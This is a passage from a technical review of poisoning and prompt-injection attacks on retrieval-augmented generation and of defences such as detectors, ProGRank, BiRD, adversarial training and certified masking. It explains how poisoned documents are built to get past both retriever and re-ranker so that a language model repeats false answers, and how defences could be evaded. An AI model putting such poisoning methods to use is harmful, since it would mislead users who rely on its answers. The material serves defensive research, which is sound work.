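Cross-encoders suppressed the attacks described above because the attack texts were meant for a retriever or a language model, but *PRADA* and *EMPRA* show that cross-encoders are vulnerable to some other attacks. In the product search, re-ranking with Qwen3-8B also lowered TAP's success rate, by 5.8 points. The re-ranker often raised TAP's products, but it left too many of them in places six to ten.

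The protection that Yang and colleagues found also depends on an unusual step. Many poisoning attacks include the target question in the document so that the retriever will return it. Yang and colleagues appended the same question to every candidate before re-ranking, which removes much of this advantage. They present the defence as a by-product of ordinary training on clean data, but they don't report how well the re-ranker works without the appended question.

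The re-ranker's protection also varies with the retriever. On HotpotQA, with the same re-ranker, prompt injection succeeded 10.4% of the time when the retriever was Contriever and 64.0% of the time when it was ANCE. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. An operator who changed only the retriever could lose most of the re-ranker's protection.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because the attacked items started at different ranks. Without a re-ranker, a poisoned document that reaches the language model is already in the retriever's top five, so adding a re-ranker can only keep it there or remove it. In the product search, the attacked product started last of ten, so a re-ranker could only leave it last or raise it.

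On the frozen lists, the gradient-based attacks moved products that started tenth up to an average place of 9.3, but products that started sixth fell to an average of 6.4. Random changes in order would produce the same pattern, because a product in last place can't fall. The much larger gains from instruction override and the CORE texts are real, since these attacks also raised products from sixth place to between third and fourth on average.

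### Attacks built for both stages

CRCP, the attack that kept its success rate in the June study, searches for text that scores well with both the retriever and the re-ranker. Its objective also rewards text that stays close to the query throughout and penalises text whose retriever score changes when the chunk boundaries move. It averages the result over several chunk sizes.

Nie and colleagues removed parts of this objective to see which ones mattered. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the full attack succeeded 92.2% of the time:

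| Version of CRCP | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete objective | 92.2% |
| Without the boundary penalty | 61.3% |
| Without the re-ranker's score | 55.8% |
| Without the reward for closeness to the query | 43.4% |
| Retriever's score only | 14.2% |

The last row supports the paper's main argument that success against the retriever alone achieves little in a full pipeline. The other rows are harder to interpret. The paper calls the re-ranker's score the most important component, but removing the reward for closeness to the query hurt the attack more. In another experiment, giving the re-ranker's score a quarter of its usual weight cut success to 45.7%, which is worse than leaving the score out. The paper doesn't explain this, so its ranking of the components is unreliable.

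Yang and colleagues take a simpler approach to both stages. Each document in their P²A attack begins with the target question, so that the retriever returns it, followed by a short, confident passage, written by a language model, that states the false answer as fact. P²A needs no access to the system. P³A then changes individual characters in these documents to raise the re-ranker's score, which requires full access to the re-ranker or a similar model. Each attack inserted five documents per question.

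| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | P²A | P³A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.8% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
| MS MARCO | 24.4% | 40.6% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA | 35.0% | 73.2% | 72.8% |

These results are for the MiniLM re-ranker and the language model Llama3-8B. Most of the improvement over PoisonedRAG came from the better passage, which any attacker could write, and the character changes added nothing on HotpotQA. The character changes also make the text look worse. One sentence in the paper's example contains both "Roman rmy" and "Chal1ns", although the paper calls the changed documents natural and readable because only about 1% of the characters differ.

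Even these attacks did better against a system with no re-ranker. On Natural Questions, P²A succeeded 91.8% of the time without a re-ranker and 63.0% with one. For P³A, the rates were 82.2% and 72.2%. Designing an attack for the re-ranker therefore reduced the drop in success at that stage but didn't eliminate it.

A larger candidate set also made the attack harder. As the set's size, K, rose from 40 to 100, P²A's success on Natural Questions fell from 76.4% to 63.0%, while P³A's fell only from 76.0% to 72.2%. A document that the retriever already ranks highly gains nothing from a larger K, but it competes with more clean documents at the re-ranker.

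P³A transferred fairly well between re-rankers. On HotpotQA, documents optimised for MiniLM succeeded 72.8% of the time against that model and 65.8% against another cross-encoder, ELECTRA. An attacker may therefore not need the exact re-ranker the system uses.

The number of inserted documents matters more on some datasets than on others. Five inserted documents can fill all five places in the language model's input, leaving no room for genuine ones. With only one inserted document, P³A still succeeded for 58.6% of Natural Questions queries, but for only 31.6% of MS MARCO queries.

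## What the defender has to protect at each stage

An adversarial document has to get past both the retriever and the re-ranker to reach a user, so a defender can stop it at either stage. The usual definition of robustness, however, doesn't count how many adversarial documents get through. In their survey, Liu and colleagues define robustness by the average quality of the rankings. One measures quality on a set of test queries, adds adversarial documents and measures again. The model f is robust if

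|M(f, original documents) − M(f, original and adversarial documents)| ≤ δ

M is a standard measure of ranking quality, such as mean reciprocal rank, and δ is the largest change the operator will accept. In most studies, the added documents number at most 10% of the originals.

### Stable quality doesn't mean a failed attack

Suppose a query has one relevant document, which ranks first, so the reciprocal rank is 1. A seller then edits an irrelevant page and lifts it from rank 95 to rank 2. The relevant document still ranks first, so the reciprocal rank is unchanged and the model is robust for this query even with δ = 0. But the seller's page now appears second in the results, and a language model that reads the top five will read it.

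Averaging over queries can also hide successful attacks. If the relevant document ranks first for all 1,000 test queries and an attacker takes first place for ten of them, the reciprocal rank for those ten falls to 0.5, but the mean falls only from 1 to 0.995. With δ = 0.01, the model still counts as robust, although the attacker succeeded on every query they targeted.

The same problem arises at the retriever, where the usual measure is recall, the share of relevant documents that are among the K candidates. If an adversarial document displaces an irrelevant one, recall doesn't change.

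In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) used PRADA, PAT and IDEM to add up to three adversarial passages to each candidate list for 3,489 MS MARCO queries. They kept only passages that the attack had moved up in the re-ranker's order, so the att success rate, as usually measured, was 100%. Mean reciprocal rank at 10 fell only from 0.392 to 0.360, so an operator with δ = 0.04 would have called the re-ranker robust. Only about one in seven of the adversarial passages outranked the relevant one, and the others don't affect mean reciprocal rank.

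### Goals that count the attacker's documents

A defender can instead aim to keep adversarial documents out of the top results. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) measures this in two ways. The poison hit rate is the share of queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top results. The poison recall rate is the average share of a query's poisoned passages that reach the top results. If an attacker inserts five passages for a query and one reaches the top five, the hit rate for that query is 1 and the recall rate is 0.2. The recall rate helps to show how much of a language model's input the attacker controls.

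Both measures work at either stage, but a system that returned nothing would score perfectly on both. They therefore need to be paired with a measure of how many relevant documents the system still returns. Like generation success, they also count pages that the system would have returned without an edit.

Certified top-K robustness is a stricter goal, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. The K in the name is the final cutoff, k. *RobustMask* (December 2025) takes the definition from CertDR, an earlier defence by Wu and colleagues. A re-ranker meets it for a query if

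Rank(q, x′) > k for every candidate x ranked below k and every x′ that differs from x in at most R words

In *RobustMask*'s version, the attacker may replace words with any others, even ones that change the meaning. The guarantee also holds if several owners edit their pages at once, since each page stays below the unedited document at rank k. It doesn't cover new documents, edits of more than R words, or edits to documents already in the top k, such as one that moves a page from fifth place to first when k is 10.

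The certificate also doesn't cover documents that the retriever didn't pass to the re-ranker. In the earlier four-document example, the re-ranker scored the candidates B, A and C at 7, 5 and 3, and the user saw only B. Suppose an edit of R words can raise a re-ranker score by at most 1.5. A can then reach 6.5 and C can reach 4.5, so neither can beat B and the certificate holds. But D, which wasn't a candidate, would have scored 6. If D's owner finds an edit of R words that gets D into the candidate set and also raises its re-ranker score to 7.5, the user sees D, even though the certificate was correct for the original candidates.

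### What each stage has to keep

For an adversarial document a and a relevant document d, the retriever should satisfy

s(q, a) < s(q, d_K) and s(q, d) ≥ s(q, d_K)

where d_K is the document at the candidate cutoff. The re-ranker has to keep the order right among a few candidates, which means above all that a scores below the document at final rank k.

At the retriever, dropping a relevant document does more harm than admitting an adversarial one. No later stage can recover the dropped document, whereas the re-ranker often filters out adversarial documents by accident. A defence at the retriever should therefore remove a document only on strong evidence. Missing an attack is more harmful at the re-ranker, because no later ranking stage can catch it. However, the defender can move a suspicious document down a few places there instead of deleting it.

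Filtering at both stages can catch more attacks than filtering at one, but it can also remove more relevant documents. If each filter independently misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both. But an attacker who writes for both stages can make both filters miss the same attacks, so the real figure may be much higher. If each filter independently removes 5% of relevant documents, together they remove 9.75%.

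The defender also has far more documents to check at indexing than in a candidate set. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 88,000 clean ones at indexing. If an attacker had inserted 50 passages and the detector caught them all, about one alarm in 1,770 would be correct. In a candidate set of 100, the same detector would flag about one clean passage per query. If one of the 100 was adversarial and the detector caught it, about half the alarms would be correct.

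Checking candidates makes alarms more informative, but it doesn't make relevant passages less likely to be flagged by mistake. If false alarms fall evenly on all clean passages, a relevant passage has a 1% chance of being flagged at either stage. If errors are also independent, about 63% of queries would have at least one false alarm among their 100 candidates. Checking only the top five results after re-ranking would reduce that share to about 5%.

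### Detectors trained on known attacks

Chen and colleagues placed detectors between BM25 and a MiniLM re-ranker and found that false alarms are not always evenly distributed. The simplest detectors removed passages with spam-like word counts, high perplexity or bad grammar. The others were BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on about 144,000 adversarial passages and their originals. One version of each classifier took only the passage as input, and another also took the query.

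The table first gives accuracy on a test in which half the passages were adversarial, then results on lists of up to 1,000 candidates, each with at most three adversarial passages.

| Detector | Accuracy | Clean passages flagged | Relevant passages lost per query | Mean reciprocal rank at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.360 |
| Spam-like word counts | 59.2% | 30.3% | 0.74 | 0.122 |
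| Perplexity | 61.4% | 26.2% | 0.31 | 0.273 |
| Grammar | 73.1% | 26.4% | 0.26 | 0.304 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.02 | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 99.4% | 0.8% | 0.13 | 0.345 |

The most accurate detector, which read the query as well as the passage, made the rankings worse than using no detector. It flagged half as many clean passages as the version that didn't read the query, but it removed over six times as many relevant ones. Adversarial passages imitate relevant ones, so a classifier that reads the query can learn to treat a good match as a sign of an attack. A false-alarm rate averaged over all clean passages doesn't show this, so a defender should also report how many relevant passages the detector removes.

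The high accuracy also depends on training the detector on the attack it has to catch. When Chen and colleagues trained the passage-only RoBERTa on *PRADA* alone, it caught 99.8% of *PRADA*'s passages, 0.4% of PAT's and none of IDEM's. The grammar detector, which was not trained on any attack, generalized better. It caught over 80% of *PRADA*'s and PAT's passages at most settings, but it flagged too many clean passages to be useful.

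The passage-only classifier could run once at indexing because it doesn't need a query. If its 1.6% false-alarm rate held for all of MS MARCO, it would flag about 141,000 clean passages. Chen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could train a similar classifier and publish only text that passes it. Chen and colleagues also left out re-indexing for simplicity, so some of the adversarial passages they detected might never have become candidates.

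### Defences on the retriever's list

The choice of retriever is a defence, since HotFlip's success rate in the full-access tests by Li and colleagues ranged from 0% to 99.5% depending on the retriever. The passages HotFlip generated for DIVER were also easy to recognise because they mixed word fragments from several languages and scripts. An operator could filter out such text at indexing, but this wouldn't stop attacks that use readable text, such as P²A.

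ProGRank, which Yin, Qi and Cheng presented in March 2026, reorders the retriever's candidates without training a new model. They suspect that an optimised passage often owes its high score to a few fragile features, so its behaviour should change when some of its words are hidden. The method tests this as follows:

1. Score the passage against the query about 20 times, each time hiding random words and switching off random parts of the network.
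2. For each run, calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters of one small layer.
3. Lower the passage's score if the gradients differ a lot between runs.

One of the two penalties in step 3 is −log of

consistency = (length of the average gradient) / √(average squared length of the gradients)

If the gradient in each of four runs were the single number 1, the consistency would be 1 and the penalty zero. If the gradients were 2, 0, 2 and 0, the average would still be 1, but the consistency would fall to about 0.71 and the penalty would rise to 0.35. The second penalty grows with the deviation of the least stable runs.

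The gate meant to concentrate the penalties on passages with high retriever scores has little effect. It multiplies the penalties by σ(s − μ), where s is the passage's score, μ is a high score for that query and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because s is a cosine similarity, it varies little, so a passage 0.3 above μ receives 57% of the penalty and one 0.3 below it still receives 43%. The second penalty alone can reach almost 6, while two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so instability can outweigh any difference in relevance.

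The tests of ProGRank used 100 queries per dataset, each with 50 clean passages and the attacker's passages. ProGRank cut the average success rate of three poisoning attacks from 88.2% to 1.1% on HotpotQA and from 67.8% to zero on Natural Questions. But the language model answered only 39.0% and 38.2% of the questions correctly. GRADA, an earlier defence that reorders documents using a graph, let slightly more attacks succeed on Natural Questions (2.8%), but the model answered 56.7% of the questions correctly. GRADA also took 0.9 seconds per query on average, compared with 4.7 for ProGRank. On HotpotQA without an attack, ProGRank lowered the score for word overlap with the correct answer from 0.440 to 0.304.

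ProGRank is the only added defence discussed here with a reported test against attacks designed to evade it. Yin, Qi and Cheng found that these attacks succeeded at most 6.0% of the time for any combination of attack and dataset. This is encouraging, but a stronger evasive attack could do better. All three of the original attacks also chose tokens by gradient, which produces the kind of text ProGRank is meant to catch. A fluent passage that states a falsehood may have no fragile features. The test also used a list of about 50 passages, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on candidates from a corpus of millions.

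BiRD, which Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BiRD*, presented in May 2026, looks for a different sign. Poisoned documents for the same query tend to have similar vectors, close to the query's and to one another's. BiRD takes the retriever's top 20 documents, uses each one as a new query and compares the resulting list with the original list. It then calculates

suspicion = (similarity to the query) / (1 − ρ)

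where ρ is the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if their shared documents are in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. BiRD removes documents that score above 2.5. A document with a similarity of 0.8 and a ρ of 0.75 scores 3.2 and is out. With the same similarity and a ρ of 0.1, it scores 0.89 and stays.

The formula also makes highly relevant documents look suspicious. If a document's vector were identical to the query's, searching with either would return the same list, so ρ would be 1 and BiRD would remove the document however useful it was. This may be why BiRD lowered accuracy on clean data in 26 of the 27 combinations of dataset, retriever and language model that Gao and colleagues tested. Across all 27, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points.

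Against PoisonedRAG, BiRD reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 6% in its best setting, but in its worst the rate was still 51%. Against prompt injection, BiRD had almost no effect, and the average success rate was about one percentage point higher with it than without. Gao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a threshold chosen using PoisonedRAG also works against prompt injection. Their table for this claim compares BiRD with three other defences but omits the undefended system, which did about as well as BiRD.

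BiRD added only 0.9 seconds per query on average. Gao and colleagues didn't test BiRD against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could try to write documents that are close enough to the query to be retrieved but produce different lists when used as queries.

### Training the re-ranker to resist edits

Adversarial training adds attacked documents to the re-ranker's training data, labelled so that the model learns not to rank them higher for the edits. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls this one of the most effective defences against attacks seen in training, but it often makes the model worse on ordinary documents. Perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT) is meant to reduce this problem by training the model to change its ranking as little as possible when someone perturbs a document. According to the survey, PIAT balances robustness to attacks with performance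 on ordinary documents better than earlier adversarial training does on several ranking models.

Researchers evaluate such training with mean reciprocal rank on clean and attacked data, the attack success rate, and the location square deviation, which measures how far documents move between the clean and attacked rankings. The location square deviation would reflect the rise of the seller's page from rank 95 to rank 2, but reciprocal rank would not.

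*RobustMask* compares two simpler kinds of adversarial training with its own method, which averages the re-ranker's scores over many copies of a document with random words masked. The table gives attack success rates (%) for the top ten on the TREC 2019 queries. The paper's captions label these figures defence success rates, but its text treats them as attack success rates. The attacks changed at most 5% of a document.

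| BERT re-ranker | Keyword stuffing | PAT | *PRADA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9 | 29.3 | 78.6 |
| Trained on altered word vectors | 73.8 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| Trained on PAT's documents | 57.1 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| 30% of words masked | 64.3 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| 60% masked | 33.3 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| 90% masked | 11.9 | 9.8 | 23.8 |

Training on PAT's documents helped a lot against *PRADA* but hardly at all against PAT itself, whose success rate fell from 29.3% to 26.8%. The percentages fit a test with about 41 documents per attack, so that drop is a single document. Training on altered word vectors raised the success rate of another attack, which inserts irrelevant sentences, from 51.2% to 75.6%. It also lowered the re-ranker's mean reciprocal rank on clean TREC data from 0.871 to 0.826.

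Heavy masking gave the best results. On clean MS MARCO data, masking 30% or 60% of the words lowered mean reciprocal rank by at most 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but *RobustMask* gives no MS MARCO figure for 90%. The tests used existing attacks, not ones designed to defeat masking.

### What random masking can guarantee

A valid certificate holds for every permitted edit, including edits by an attacker who knows the defence, so it would make a test against such an attacker unnecessary. CertDR and RobustMask both try to provide one through random smoothing, which averages the score over many randomly altered copies of a document. CertDR replaces words with random synonyms, so its certificate covers only synonym swaps and assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. RobustMask hides words instead and doesn't need such a list.

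Suppose a document has T words, the attacker changes R of them and each copy leaves m random words visible. If all the changed words happen to be hidden, the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The probability that at least one changed word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, m) / C(T, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b words from a. Only copies with a visible change can affect the average. For a document of 50 words, Δ is:

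| Words changed | 90% masked (5 visible) | 30% masked (35 visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.999 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

If scores run from 0 to 1, the attack can raise the average by at most β · Δ, where β is the average score of the copies with a visible change. The document at rank k + 1 therefore can't overtake the one at rank k if

(smoothed score at rank k) − (smoothed score at rank k + 1) ≥ β · Δ

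With 90% masking, β = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the certificate covers up to two changed words. Changing two words gives a Δ of 0.19, while changing three gives 0.28, which exceeds the gap.

*RobustMask* reports much stronger results, claiming to certify over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content. For a 50-word document, that is 15 words, so even with 90% masking, certification would require the scores at ranks 10 and 11 to differ by 0.85 if β = 1. The scores of neighbouring documents in a ranking rarely differ by that much.

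Two problems in the method may explain the result. The published theorem multiplies β · Δ by one divided by the number of possible masks, which is a mistake because Δ already accounts for the probability of each mask. With five visible words out of 50, this factor is about one in 2.1 million, which would let almost any gap pass. *RobustMask* also estimates β by averaging sampled scores, but an attacker could choose words that score higher than the sample. A guarantee against all replacement words would have to assume the worst case, β = 1, as earlier work on images did.

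Certificates are usually measured by the certified robust query rate, the share of queries for which the guarantee holds. *RobustMask* reports 58% for the top ten, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Because of the two problems, the 58% isn't proven. The lower attack success rates in the experiments don't depend on the theorem, so masking still looks promising as a practical defence.

However, it requires a lot of computation. *RobustMask* tested 50, 100 and 200 copies per document and found little difference in ranking quality, so 50 may be enough. But with K = 100, even 50 copies per document means running the re-ranker 5,000 times per query instead of 100. The copies can run in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

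A dense retriever could use masking with less computation, because the average inner product over the copies equals the query's inner product with their average vector, which the operator could compute once at indexing. But in a corpus of millions, the documents at ranks K and K + 1 usually have almost the same score. With a gap of 0.001, the condition would fail after a single changed word, so this kind of certificate is much better suited to the re-ranker.

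The table matches each threat to the property that the defender has to protect.

| Threat | Property to protect | Defence | Metric | Tested against an attacker who knows of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adversarial document enters the candidate set | No adversarial documents in the top K | A retriever that resists poisoning | Poison hit rate at K | Yes, with full access to the retriever |
| A filter removes a relevant document before re-ranking | Relevant documents stay in the top K | A high threshold for removal | Recall at K, relevant documents lost per query | Not applicable |
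| Optimised passages rank high on the retriever's list | Few or no poisoned passages among the results passed on | ProGRank | Poison hit rate and poison recall rate, clean answer quality | Yes, on lists of about 50 passages |
| Several similar poisoned documents target one query | No poisoned documents in the language model's input | BiRD | Attack success rate, clean accuracy | No |
| A known type of edit raises a candidate | Correct order, with relevant documents kept | Trained detector that doesn't read the query | Mean reciprocal rank after removal, relevant documents lost per query | No |
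| An edit like those in the training data raises a candidate | Order of the candidates | Adversarial training, including PIAT | Clean and attacked mean reciprocal rank, location square deviation | Not in the comparison above |
| An edit of up to R words lifts a candidate from below k | Membership of the top k | Random smoothing or masking | Certified robust query rate | Not for masking, though a valid certificate would cover one |
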